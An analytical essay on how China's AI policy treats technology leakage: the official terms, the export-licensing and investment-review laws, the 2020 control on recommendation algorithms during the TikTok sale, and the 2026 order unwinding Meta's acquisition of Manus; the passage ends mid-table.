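# Preventing technology leakage as a goal of China's AI policy

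## What Chinese authorities mean by technology leakage

In Chinese policy, technology leakage is the transfer of valued technology or know-how to foreign parties without the state's permission. It includes theft, but Chinese authorities have also come to see a possible loss to the country when a technology's owner sells it, moves a company abroad, takes a job overseas or publishes the work. In artificial intelligence, the assets that could leak are models, the methods for building them, the companies that own them and the specialists who know how they work.

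Most of the rules predate today's AI industry, and officials have extended them to cover it. In 2020 they put recommendation algorithms under export licensing while the sale of TikTok was under discussion. In 2026 they ordered that Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus be undone and explicitly tied exit bans to breaches of the technology export rules. That October they circulated a draft list of controlled AI technologies. Over the same years, Chinese companies released many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify, and Xi Jinping praised openness in a July 2026 speech. The two policies seem less contradictory in Chinese official language than in English.

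### The words officials use

Chinese law neither defines technology leakage nor has a single term for it. Outside analysts are the main users of the English phrase. Chien-Fu Chen of Tamkang University in Taiwan, for instance, uses it in *Open Doors, Tighter Controls*, an essay for GRICI, a Japanese institute that studies China, when listing the kinds of cross-border movement that now face closer control. Officials choose among half a dozen Chinese words, mostly according to the law they are applying.

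The closest literal match for "leakage" is 泄露 (*xièlòu*, "to leak out"). Legislators use it for secrets and personal information. The Criminal Law makes 泄露国家秘密 ("leaking state secrets") an offence. The contraction 泄密 (*xièmì*, "leaking secrets") is the everyday term at the National Administration of State Secrets Protection, which oversees classification, and the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service. Both words imply that the information is confidential, so a training method that a laboratory has already described at a conference cannot leak in this sense, however valuable it is.

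The Chinese terms 外流 (*wàiliú*, "flowing outward") and 流失 (*liúshī*, "draining away") refer to the loss of things that were never secret. Journalists and policy commentators use them for technology, talent and capital. They rarely appear in statutes, probably because they describe an economic trend rather than a specific act that officials could prohibit.

"Diffusion", 扩散 (*kuòsàn*), is the most awkward word of the set, since it can be good or bad depending on who is speaking. In the Export Control Law of 2020 it forms part of 防扩散, "non-proliferation", a term from nuclear and missile control. In the New Generation AI Development Plan (*新一代人工智能发展规划*, 2017), diffusion is desirable, and the State Council, China's cabinet, proposed a public patent pool to promote the "利用与扩散" ("use and diffusion") of new AI technology. There is no settled phrase for uncontrolled diffusion. The nearest in recent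 AI policy is 失控, "loss of control". Graham Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Xi ended the July 2026 speech by urging better measures against it. Webster also cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who cautions that "control" in that passage means more than keeping an AI system from going rogue.

The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which runs export controls and technology trade, uses the drier term 技术出口 ("technology export") for any transfer of technology from inside China to outside it through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. This includes patent licences and technical services. MOFCOM describes harmful transfers as damaging 产业安全 ("industrial security") or 技术安全 ("technological security"). Both ideas appear in State Council Order No. 841, in force since 15 September 2026, which lets MOFCOM and other authorities stop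 citizens from leaving the country after certain breaches of the export rules. The breach must be one that "may endanger national industrial or technological security", in the wording of CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026), a law firm's briefing. A possible effect on an industry or a technology is enough, so nobody has to show that a secret got out. GRICI points out that terms of this kind leave officials a great deal of room for interpretation.

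The word 安全 is difficult to translate because it means both "safety", protection from accidents, and "security", protection from deliberate harm. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a translation published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, switches between the two at the translators' discretion and includes a note to warn readers. An official Chinese sentence about AI 安全 may therefore refer to a model that gives false answers, a foreign spy, or both, and readers can tell which only from the context.

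In most of these usages, a transfer can count as leakage even if the technology's owner agrees to it. Ordinary trade-secret law protects the owner, so a transfer with the owner's consent is no offence, but under the technology trade rules a transfer of restricted technology abroad also needs a licence. A founder who sells an algorithm developed by their own company may therefore have exported restricted technology illegally without stealing anything. The English word "leakage" obscures this because it suggests that something escaped against its holder's will.

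### The national security outlook and the equal-weight formula

The doctrine behind the vocabulary dates from April 2014, when Xi set out the "overall national security outlook" (总体国家安全观) at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, a new Communist Party body. He named eleven fields of national security, which included economic, cultural, ecological, and science and technology security (科技安全) as well as military and territorial security. This widened the grounds for action considerably, because a commercially important technology leaving the country can be a security matter under this doctrine even when it has no military use.

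The National Security Law of 2015 wrote this outlook into statute. One sentence of the law commits the state to developing core technologies under its own control and to strengthening its capacity for 科技保密, "keeping science and technology secret". A separate article provides for security review of foreign investment and of key technologies. These provisions are general and do not mention AI, but later rules on exports and investment are based on them.

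Besides the outlook, Chinese authorities use a formula about balancing development and security. Webster quotes the 2014 version: "development is the foundation of security, and security is a precondition of development." The 2023 regulation on generative AI, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies, has a shorter one, 发展和安全并重, "equal emphasis on development and security". The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, uses 统筹发展和安全, literally "to coordinate development and security". EUCLERA, a technical assistance project on Chinese legal reform, translates this as "Ensuring both development and security" in its *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. The Export Control Law names security first (统筹安全和发展). The order may not be significant, though it suits a law that restricts exports.

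The formula does not work as a decision rule because it assigns no weights to its values and identifies no case in which one must give way. An official who refuses an export licence can cite it as legitimately as one who applauds an open release. Webster describes the government as recognising that development and security can conflict while insisting on both, and takes Xi's July 2026 speech as evidence that the leadership has not yet resolved the tension. That seems the better reading. The doctrine does not specify which AI technologies may leave the country, so officials have to consult the lists and procedures underneath it.

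### How much the national AI plans have to do with leakage

If preventing leakage were a core goal of China's AI strategy, it would probably appear in the main strategy documents. The three most important are the 2017 plan, the "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025, and the 2026 five-year plan.

In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council saw China as behind and was concerned with acquiring foreign technology. It listed weaknesses including a lack of major original results, gaps in core algorithms and high-end chips, and far fewer top specialists than the country needed. It proposed special channels for recruiting foreign scientists, invited foreign companies to open AI research centres in China, and encouraged domestic researchers to work with the world's leading institutes. It also offered to help Chinese AI companies with overseas mergers, equity investments and research centres, the kind of cross-border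 activity that regulators would later examine for signs of leakage.

One of the 2017 plan's four basic principles was 开源开放, which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) renders as "Open-Source and Open". Webster notes that the phrase then referred broadly to open-source development and to sharing advances across sectors, including between civilian and military research. It was not a position on releasing model weights, since, as he points out, the drafters could not have known that a Google paper from a few weeks before would lead to large language models. The plan mentions secrecy (保密) once, in a call to study how AI affects "national security and secrecy". The State Council was worried there about what AI might do to existing secrets, and did not raise the question of keeping AI itself secret.

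DeepSeek's reasoning model, released in January 2025, showed in Webster's account that Chinese developers were less far behind than the world, and probably many Chinese officials, had supposed. China now had AI technology worth guarding. Yet the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), the "AI Plus" opinions issued that August, went further towards openness than the 2017 plan had. The opinions described AI as an "international public good" (国际公共产品), called for technology that is "open-source and accessible" in CSET's translation, and suggested that universities give course credit for open-source contributions. Their section on 安全 covers opaque models, hallucination, algorithmic discrimination, monitoring and emergency response, but does not mention foreign acquisition of Chinese know-how.

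The 2025 opinions come closest to addressing leakage in a line on personnel, in which the State Council encouraged companies to use shares and stock options for "引才留才用才" ("attracting, retaining and using talent"). Retaining talent is relevant to leakage, but the State Council proposed to do it through pay.

The 15th Five-Year Plan (*中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*) is harder to classify. According to DigiChina's *Forum* on its technology content, it is the first such plan since the current kind of AI became popular and since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips. Its AI chapters continue the 2025 line, with passages on open-source institutions and an open global ecosystem. The verb 泄露 ("leak") appears in the chapter on AI governance, but its object is private information.

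The 15th Five-Year Plan sets out controls in its chapter on trade and investment. It commits to "完善出口管制体系" ("improve the export control system"), to carry out security review of foreign investment to a high standard, and to strengthen security review of Chinese investment abroad. The section on Chinese investment abroad also encourages AI companies to find uses for their products overseas. Together, these passages suggest that the planners welcome foreign sales of Chinese AI but want some control over the ownership and know-how behind it. The chapter on national security includes a line on protecting state secrets in key fields. The plan also calls for a national list of "critical and emerging technologies" (关键和新兴技术), whose stated purpose is to steer research. The list could easily be used to identify the technologies China most wants to keep from leaking, although the planners do not make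 that connection.

None of the three documents sets a numerical target for keeping technology in China. The 2017 targets were for the size of the industry, culminating in a core sector worth more than one trillion yuan by 2030. The 2025 targets were for adoption, with new smart devices and AI agents to reach over 70% of users by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. The five-year plan's security objective has figures only for grain and energy production.

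On this evidence, leakage prevention is better described as a constraint on AI strategy than as a core goal like catching up, spreading AI through the economy or reducing dependence on foreign suppliers. The constraint comes from security and trade law, and officials apply it to AI as they do to batteries or rare earths. This conclusion is tentative. National plans are partly promotional, and a government seeking foreign users has little reason to publish its fears about leakage in them. The omission of leakage from a plan is therefore weak evidence about what ministries do. The five-year plan also predates Order No. 841 by some months, and the draft list of AI technologies came later still. As such rules accumulate, they can come to shape the strategy even if no plan mentions them.

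Officials have given one agency a role in both aims, a further hint that they do not see the two as conflicting. The State Council's 2025 opinions make the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planner, responsible for coordinating the AI Plus campaign. The NDRC also houses the office that reviews foreign investments on security grounds and can have them undone.

### The legal routes

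The oldest tool is the licensing of technology exports, under State Council regulations from 2001. Prohibited technology (禁止出口) may not be exported, restricted technology (限制出口) needs a licence, and for everything else the exporter only has to register the contract. MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology list the prohibited and restricted technologies in the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, where "control points" (控制要点) narrow each entry to particular processes or parameters. Techniques for extracting and separating rare earths, for instance, are prohibited.

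The rules require exporters of restricted technology to get the state's approval both before substantive negotiations and after signing a contract. The exporter first applies for a letter of intent, and officials have thirty working days to examine the technology and the trade case. Only after receiving the letter may the exporter begin substantive negotiations with a foreign party. Once the parties have signed a contract, the exporter applies for a licence, and the contract takes effect on the day the licence is issued.

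The 2001 regulations also include a general policy of encouraging exports of "mature, industrialised" technology. Frontier AI is close to the opposite, so although the policy doesn't ban any exports, reviewers will probably be less receptive to applications to export it.

Around this licensing system the authorities have several other routes, most of them created or rewritten since 2020.

| Route | Who decides | Trigger | Sanction |
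|---|---|---|---|
| Technology trade regulations (2001) and the export catalogue | MOFCOM, with the Ministry of Science and Technology | Transfer abroad of prohibited technology, or of restricted technology without a licence | Loss of the gains; fines of one to five times the gains; prosecution in serious cases |
| Export Control Law (2020) | MOFCOM for dual-use items; other agencies for military and nuclear items | Unlicensed export of controlled goods, services, technology or technical data, or their supply to a foreign person | Fines of five to ten times the value of the business for larger cases; suspension of business; prosecution |
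| Foreign investment security review (2021) | An office at the NDRC, which the NDRC and MOFCOM lead jointly | Foreign investment in defence-related fields, or foreign control of a company in important information technology, internet services or key technologies | Conditions or refusal; an order to sell the shares or assets and restore the earlier position |
| State secrets law (revised 2024) | National Administration of State Secrets Protection; police and state security for crimes | Disclosure of classified information, which may be scientific or technical | Discipline at work; prison; for supplying secrets abroad, long terms and in the gravest cases death |
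| Counter-Espionage Law (revised 2023) | Ministry of State Security | Stealing or illegally providing secrets, intelligence, or other documents and data that bear on national security | Up to fifteen days' detention and fines; prosecution; exit bans |
| Data Security Law (2021) | CAC and sector regulators | Sending important data abroad in breach of the rules | Fines of up to 10 million yuan; suspension of business |
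| Border control (2012 exit and entry law; Order No. 841 of 2026) | MOFCOM and other authorities decide; border officers enforce | Under Order No. 841, a breach of export control or technology trade rules that may endanger industrial or technological security | Exit ban, for which the order sets no maximum length |

The first two rows are easy to confuse. The Export Control Law grew out of weapons control and covers military goods, nuclear goods and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military applications. The catalogue covers technology that the state values for any reason, including commercial ones. An AI technique with no plausible military use could therefore be in the catalogue but not on the dual-use list. The Export Control Law is broader in one respect, because it covers supply to a foreign person even when nothing crosses a border.

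One transaction can also fall under several rows of the table. The sale of an AI company to a foreign buyer is an investment, very likely a technology export, and possibly a transfer of important data. Trial measures issued by the State Council's General Office in 2018 joined two of these reviews. The measures require reviewers to consider the effect on national security and on China's capacity to innovate in core technologies when patents or software copyrights pass to foreigners through a technology export or an acquisition. The second test is close to a definition of harmful leakage, although the measures concern intellectual property and were issued before most of the routes in the table existed in their present form.

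Order No. 841 adds a link between trade offences and exit bans, which fall on individuals, such as a chief engineer, rather than on their company. CMS reads the order, together with new State Council regulations on outbound investment, as an express legal basis for restricting the travel of Chinese nationals in cases that involve technology exports. It expects Chinese companies to become more cautious and their deals to slow down. The table omits prior travel approval, where a specialist must ask permission before each trip, because this requirement usually comes from an employer or a local agency and not from any published law.

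### Four channels

The legal routes divide technology leakage by agency. Dividing it by what leaks is also useful, because different things leak in different ways and a control that works on one may be useless against another.

Artefacts are files and documents, such as model weights, source code and training recipes. The weights hold most of the result of an expensive training run, yet fit on a few drives. Copying them leaves the original in place, so a theft may go unnoticed, and publishing them is irreversible. The catalogue and the Export Control Law cover the licensing or sale of such files reasonably well. Free publication fits less well with a legal concept built around trade, investment and cooperation.

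Data includes training sets, user records and whatever people type into a foreign chatbot. The Data Security Law protects two classes, "important data" and the more sensitive "core data", and its restrictions depend more on the class than on who receives the data. Planners still want some data to cross borders. In a passage on opening Chinese science to the world, the 15th Five-Year Plan calls for research data to do so in a "safe and orderly" way (安全有序).

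Engineers who have trained large models have unwritten knowledge, such as which approaches failed and how to rescue an unstable training run, that inspecting their laptops at the airport would not reveal. According to GRICI, the main rationale for the technology clause in Order No. 841 is that limits on personnel could control tacit knowledge that document screening cannot capture. The secrecy law has long placed similar limits on staff with access to classified work, who need approval to go abroad and face restrictions on travel and new jobs for a period after they leave their posts. Most AI engineers at private companies have never held a classified post, so to retain them the authorities have had to choose between inducements, in the form of the shares and options in the 2025 opinions, and the newer restrictions at the border.

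The remaining channel is the movement of companies and capital, which is the hardest to separate from normal business. A foreign firm may buy a Chinese start-up, or the founders may set up a parent company in another country and move the senior staff there. Each step may be lawful on its own. A buyer who acquires an AI company this way gets its weights, its records and most of its engineers in a single deal. Regulators examine technologies one at a time for export licences, so they can miss such a transfer if nobody applies for one. In an investment review, they examine who will control the company, and they can review a deal after it has closed.

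## The 2020 control on recommendation algorithms and the sale of TikTok

The technology export rules first became prominent in AI during the dispute over TikTok, a short-video app with about 170 million users in the United States. TikTok is owned by ByteDance, a private company based in Beijing. Much of the app's appeal comes from its recommendation algorithm, a machine-learning system that picks each user's next video based on what that user has watched, followed and commented on. In the summer of 2020, President Trump was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business to a US buyer. On 28 August, while ByteDance was negotiating a sale, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology added personalised recommendation to the restricted technologies in the export catalogue.

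### The new entries

The ministries had last revised the catalogue in 2008. The law firm White & Case counts 23 new restricted items in the 2020 revision, changes to the description of 21 others, and nine removals. Recommendation technology came in through a changed description. The ministries appended five technologies to an existing item on information processing, which CSET's *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog of Prohibited or Restricted Technology* translates under their original numbers:

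- 17: "Speech synthesis technology", including methods for recording and tagging speech and for analysing its features.
- 18: "Artificial intelligence (AI) interactive interface technology", including speech recognition, microphone arrays and voice wake-up.
- 19: "Speech evaluation technology", including automated scoring of reading aloud and of spoken expression.
- 20: "Intelligent grading technology", including recognition of photographed handwriting and marking of Chinese and English exams.
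- 21: "Personalized recommendation technology based on data analysis."

Item 21 is the only item without examples. Its Chinese wording, 基于数据分析的个性化信息推送服务技术, refers to a service that "pushes" personalised information to people, which describes news feeds and shopping apps as well as TikTok. Reviewers therefore have to decide how much of a recommendation system the item covers.

None of the entries mentions ByteDance. A day later, the state news agency Xinhua quoted Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics, who said that items 18 and 21 "may involve" the company's technology. CSET's translator took the article as a sign that the leadership was moving towards blocking the sale. The translator added that the leadership could still let the sale go ahead, because Xinhua had quoted an academic and not an official.

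The Ministry of Commerce denied any such purpose. Its stated aims included regulating technology exports and "safeguarding national economic security" (Xinhua, *China lists new limits on tech exports*, 2020). On 3 September, it called the revision a routine adjustment that targeted no specific company (Zhong, *'No bias in tech export curbs'*, 2020).

### How an exporter gets a licence

MOFCOM and the science ministry set out the procedure in their 2009 measures on prohibited and restricted technology exports (禁止出口限制出口技术管理办法). The State Council's regulations give MOFCOM the power to decide, but the measures pass that power to the commerce department of the province where the exporter is based. ByteDance would have applied to the commerce authorities of Beijing, which ranks as a province. Guangdong's commerce department has published a guide showing how it divides up the time for the procedure.

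| Step | Who acts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy review, if the technology is also a state secret | Secrecy authorities | Must come before the application |
| Application for a letter of intent | Exporter | Must come before substantive negotiations |
| Transfer of the file to the science department | Provincial commerce department | 5 working days |
| Technical review | Provincial science department, with outside experts | 15 working days |
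| Trade review and decision on the letter of intent | Provincial commerce department | 10 working days in Guangdong; 30 in all for the first stage |
| Negotiation and signature | Exporter and foreign party | Within the letter's three-year validity |
| Check of the signed contract and decision on the licence | Provincial commerce department | 15 working days |

The government's review therefore takes 45 working days, or about nine weeks, not counting the negotiation between its two stages. ByteDance was already in talks when the ministries published item 21, so it would have had to wait for a letter of intent, probably until October, before discussing any transfer of the algorithm.

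Officials judge the merits of an export in the first stage. The technical reviewers consider whether it would endanger national security, whether it fits science and industrial policy, and whether it would help sell Chinese equipment and high-technology products. The trade reviewers consider trade policy, the benefit to the economy and China's international commitments. These criteria are broad enough to support almost any decision. In the second stage, officials check only that the contract is genuine.

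### A sale, a licence and a retrained copy

An outright sale of TikTok with its algorithm would have transferred code and trade secrets from China to a foreign owner. It would therefore have required every step in the table, except the secrecy review if the algorithm was not a state secret. A sale of the American business without the algorithm would probably have needed no export licence, since user accounts, a brand and shares in a US company are not technologies in the catalogue, but the buyer would have had to build its own recommendation system.

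Licensing the algorithm to an American operator requires the same approvals as selling it, since the State Council's regulations treat both as technology exports. ByteDance would still own the algorithm under a licence, but its duties to the Chinese authorities could last longer than after a sale. Engineers change recommendation systems constantly, and each update sent from Beijing could be a further export. If an update went beyond the approved content, ByteDance would have to seek approval again. An exporter that exceeds the scope of its export licence risks a fine of one to three times its gains, and prosecution in serious cases.

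The third possibility was to export a copy of the recommendation system and retrain it in the United States on American data. Such a system consists of code and numerical parameters learned from users' behaviour, and retraining means learning the parameters again from different data. ByteDance would need a licence to send the copy abroad. Retraining it there would not be another export, because no technology would leave China at that point. But if engineers in Beijing advised on the work, that technical service would also be an export.

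Some of the code may already have been on American servers before August 2020, so ByteDance could have argued that it had already left China. But the regulations contain no exemption for transfers within a corporate group, so later updates sent to TikTok's American subsidiary could have needed approval too. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group at Georgia Tech, similarly asked whether the eventual deal marked a shift from sharing technology within one company to exporting a separate package.

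### From the 2024 law to the joint venture

No sale followed in 2020. In April 2024 the US Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control of its American operations by 19 January 2025. A qualifying divestiture had to rule out any continuing operational relationship, including "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm". The law therefore appeared to exclude a continuing licence for the algorithm, while an outright sale of it needed Chinese approval.

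The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump postponed enforcement five times, according to *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition* (Ballou, 2026), a filing for investors and a former employee who are challenging the eventual deal in court. American and Chinese negotiators reached a framework for that deal in Madrid in September 2025, during talks that also covered tariffs and export controls. Wang Jingtao, deputy director of the CAC, said afterwards that the two sides had agreed in principle on licensing the algorithm and on having another party run the American data and content security business. According to China Daily, he added that the government would "examine and approve" the technology export under Chinese law. The Internet Governance Project words the same remark as "review and screen", which sounds less like a promise to approve the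 export.

Other Chinese officials were similarly cautious. Li Chenggang, a vice-minister of commerce, said that China would not seek an agreement at the expense of its principles or its companies' interests (Xing and Wang, *China, US reach basic consensus on TikTok*, 2025). At the end of October, the Commerce Ministry promised to resolve the matter properly but gave no specifics (Bloomberg, *China Says It Will Work With the US on Resolving TikTok Issue*, 2025). On 25 December, its spokesperson hoped for a solution that complied with Chinese law and balanced the interests involved (MLex, *Beijing urges balanced outcome as TikTok weighs US joint venture*, 2025).

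By then the companies had signed. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, told staff in a December memo that ByteDance would keep the algorithm's intellectual property and license it to a new American joint venture for a fee. *ByteDance to Have Largest Single Stake in New TikTok US Security JV* (Lv, 2025) lists the shareholdings: 19.9% for ByteDance, just under the American limit of 20%; 15% each for the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX; and 30.1% for affiliates of existing ByteDance investors.

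The deal closed on 22 January 2026. According to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, the joint venture is to "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm on American user data in Oracle's cloud and review the source code with Oracle's help. ByteDance's side still runs advertising, e-commerce and marketing, the main sources of revenue. Gordon (2026) considered ByteDance a possible winner in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*.

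On the day the sale closed, Trump thanked Xi for "ultimately, approving the Deal", which is the clearest public sign that China gave permission. No Chinese agency appears to have published an export licence for the algorithm, but this is weak evidence that none was granted, because the 2009 measures only require provinces to report their approvals to MOFCOM once a year.

The terms of ByteDance's licence to the joint venture are also private. MLex's *TikTok's licensing plan shows app's role as bargaining chip* (September 2025) mentioned a possible term of ten years. In May 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked the joint venture for a copy of the agreement. He also asked whether ByteDance had handed over the source code once or would continue to oversee it, and whether retraining would reach the core recommendation system (Markey 2026). The answers would matter in China too, because one export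 licence could more easily cover a single transfer than years of updates. Ballou alleges that the American and global businesses still share software systems and AI models. If so, technology may still be flowing in both directions.

The US Justice Department nevertheless treats the retrained algorithm as a separate product. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) concluded that it would be inaccurate to attribute the app's current code to ByteDance, because the joint venture is revising the most critical component. That August, the White House budget office lifted the ban on TikTok on government devices (Vought, *Rescission of M-23-13*, 2026). The Justice Department's conclusion need not contradict Chew's memo, since ByteDance can own the rights to the original algorithm while another company develops a version of it. The ambiguity suits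 both governments, because American officials can call the algorithm independent and Chinese officials can say that no one forced a Chinese company to sell it.

### Bargaining tool or general policy

The timing suggests that the control was a bargaining tool. The ministries left the catalogue unrevised for twelve years, then published the new version during negotiations over TikTok. Five years later, US and Chinese negotiators in Madrid discussed the algorithm along with other trade disputes. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained there of "aggressive asks" from the Chinese side, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Says China Made ‘Aggressive Asks’ as TikTok Deal Lingers* (2025). Chinese officials also accepted a deal in which an American company inspects the source code, which they would hardly have done if their overriding aim had been to keep the algorithm's workings from foreigners.

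The ministries collected public comments on a draft revision in 2018. White & Case describes the 2020 amendments as based on that draft, so the revision as a whole was not a response to the TikTok dispute, though the draft may not have included recommendation algorithms. The neighbouring entries are better evidence of a general policy. They include exam marking and speech scoring, which had no bearing on TikTok's sale, and officials who wanted only to obstruct the sale could have added item 21 alone. TikTok's algorithm was also close to the "mature, industrialised" technology whose export the State Council's regulations encourage. By restricting it, the ministries showed that they were willing to control AI for its commercial value.

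The Internet Governance Project sees TikTok as both a bargaining chip and a showcase for China's new export controls, which it thinks Chinese officials modelled partly on American ones. The control outlasted the first dispute. In December 2023 the ministries repealed the 2020 adjustment and issued a complete new catalogue through Announcement No. 57, but in September 2025 officials still said that exporting TikTok's technology needed their review.

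The ministries were probably already extending the catalogue to commercial AI, and the TikTok talks probably influenced when they published the new entries and how strictly they applied them. Other companies could learn little from the result. A start-up with a voice assistant or a personalised shopping feed might have held restricted technology since August 2020, but the only famous precedent was a deal that two governments had negotiated, and its licence terms were not public.

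## The order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus

On 27 April 2026, the NDRC announced that its security review office had prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and told the parties to cancel the deal. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research or coding with little human supervision. Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, had completed the purchase four months earlier. Chinese officials ordered the cancellation even though Manus's founders had moved their whole company to Singapore before selling it. In the TikTok talks, officials had dealt with one algorithm whose owner stayed in Beijing.

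### From Beijing to Singapore

The company's founder, Xiao Hong, started a software business in Wuhan around 2015 and set up Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in April 2022, according to Chambers' *Offshore shell, onshore roots*, a legal analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer. A sister company in Singapore, Butterfly Effect Pte, followed around 2023. The team released Manus by invitation around 6 March 2025. *Behind the Prohibition of Foreign Investment in the Manus Acquisition* (Peng, Shen and Sun, 2026) says that another Beijing company, Red Butterfly Technology, launched it, and that this company had a subsidiary in Wuhan and parent companies in Hong Kong and the Cayman Islands. The two accounts differ on the corporate structure, but both say that engineers in China built the product.

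In April 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round for Manus at a reported valuation of $500 million, and a Benchmark partner joined the company's board. According to Peng and colleagues, the company decided in June to move its headquarters to Singapore. In July it shut its Chinese offices, as Crellin (2026) reports in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*. It also laid off staff in China, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

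Pressure from the United States gave the founders reasons to leave China. US rules in force since January 2025 restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies, which made Benchmark's stake a legal risk. Manus had not trained its own large language model. Its agent ran on Western models, and the Internet Governance Project's *Identity engineering* (2026) reports that the company wanted to keep using American ones such as Claude. Crellin adds that the move let Manus avoid Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad. Chinese commentators later emphasised this motive, but the American pressures alone would probably have been enough to prompt the move.

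On 29 December 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026) reports that Meta promised there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" and that Manus would end its services and operations in China. The promise was probably meant to reassure Washington, but it also confirmed to officials in Beijing that no part of the company would remain in China.

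The parties never disclosed a price. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) puts it at around $2 billion, Chan's colleagues at other news agencies put it at more than $2 billion, and Axios, which Chambers cites, reports about $2.5 billion. The best estimate is $2 billion or a little more. In June, The Information reported that Manus's early investors planned to buy the company back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). A buyback price need not match the original one, but it would be odd for Meta to accept much less than it had paid for a fast-growing business.

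### From the first inquiry to the order

On 8 January 2026, MOFCOM spokesperson He Yadong responded to a South China Morning Post reporter who had asked whether the ministry was examining the deal for breaches of technology export controls. He said that the government supported lawful international business, but that companies had to follow Chinese law when investing overseas, exporting technology, sending data abroad or making cross-border acquisitions. The ministry and other agencies would assess whether the deal complied with the rules on export control, technology trade and outbound investment. The spokesperson did not list foreign investment security review, the procedure that officials eventually used. In *China Essentials* (2026), MERICS, a research institute in Berlin, already interpreted the inquiry as a sign of fears about an AI "tech exodus".

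In March the NDRC summoned Xiao and a co-founder, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing, questioned them about possible breaches of the foreign investment rules, and told them that they could not leave China. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) summarises the Financial Times report of these events, which relies on three anonymous sources. Both men lived in Singapore. The questions suggest that the NDRC was already considering the investment rules a month before its order.

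The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Chambers, instead reported that officials had advised two executives not to leave for the time being, without imposing a formal exit ban. Border officers would enforce a formal ban but might not stop someone who ignored advice. In practice, founders awaiting a decision on their company could hardly have ignored such advice. On 2 April, MOFCOM said it was not aware of the matter. No Chinese agency appears to have confirmed either version, so the restriction is known only from anonymous sources.

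The NDRC's one-sentence announcement of 27 April did not name Meta or give reasons. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) translates the decision as one to "prohibit foreign investment in the Manus acquisition project". Meta responded that the transaction "complied fully with applicable law" and said it expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry". President Trump was due to visit Beijing less than a month later.

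In *The Manus Decision* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis calls the order the first publicly confirmed use of the security review to unwind a cross-border AI transaction. The rules do not require officials to publish their decisions, so they may have stopped other deals privately.

### Undoing the deal

By then Meta had integrated Manus's operations, as the law firm O'Melveny notes in *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026). By 12 June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). The investors planning the buyback included Tencent, the Chinese internet company, and the venture capital firms HSG and ZhenFund. The Information also reported that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a Hong Kong stock listing.

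On 11 August Manus told its users that it was returning to independence. On 23 and 24 August it would delete data that some of them had generated on or after 29 December 2025, the day of Meta's purchase. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) explains that these users could back up their data on the 23rd and restore it on the 25th, losing access to their accounts for about two days. The company attributed the deletion to "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world". The cutoff date suggests that the aim was to remove records from the months under Meta's ownership, although users could restore the same data to a system that Meta no longer owned.

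Manus resumed independent operations under its founding team by early September, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). On 8 October its parent announced that it had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, with Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also taking part. *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) gives a valuation of about twice what Meta had paid. The Information had put annualised revenue at about $500 million in June. An anonymous source told Reuters that a listing in Hong Kong will not begin before 2027, in a report carried by AsiaOne as *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

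Shares and data are easier to return than knowledge. Meta's engineers could have learned how Manus's agent worked during the four months before the order, and no regulator can undo that. Chambers doubts that a business like this can cleanly return to its earlier state once its teams and systems have merged with the buyer's. The order recovered control of the company and probably most of its future work, but it may have come too late to keep some of the know-how from Meta.

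### How the security review works

The procedure comes from the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment (外商投资安全审查办法), which the NDRC and MOFCOM issued in December 2020. The Measures took effect on 18 January 2021 and apply to investments that foreigners make "directly or indirectly" within China, including new projects, purchases of shares or assets in domestic companies, and investment by other means.

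Foreign investors must file in advance in two situations. Any investment in defence industries, or near military facilities, requires a filing whatever the size of the stake. In a longer list of fields, which includes important information technology and internet services and "key technologies" (关键技术), investors must file only if they would gain actual control. A stake of 50% or more counts as control. So does a smaller stake with enough votes to sway the board or shareholders, or any other arrangement that gives the investor major influence over business decisions, personnel, finance or technology.

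After a filing, the review office works through up to three stages.

| Stage | Time limit | Possible results |
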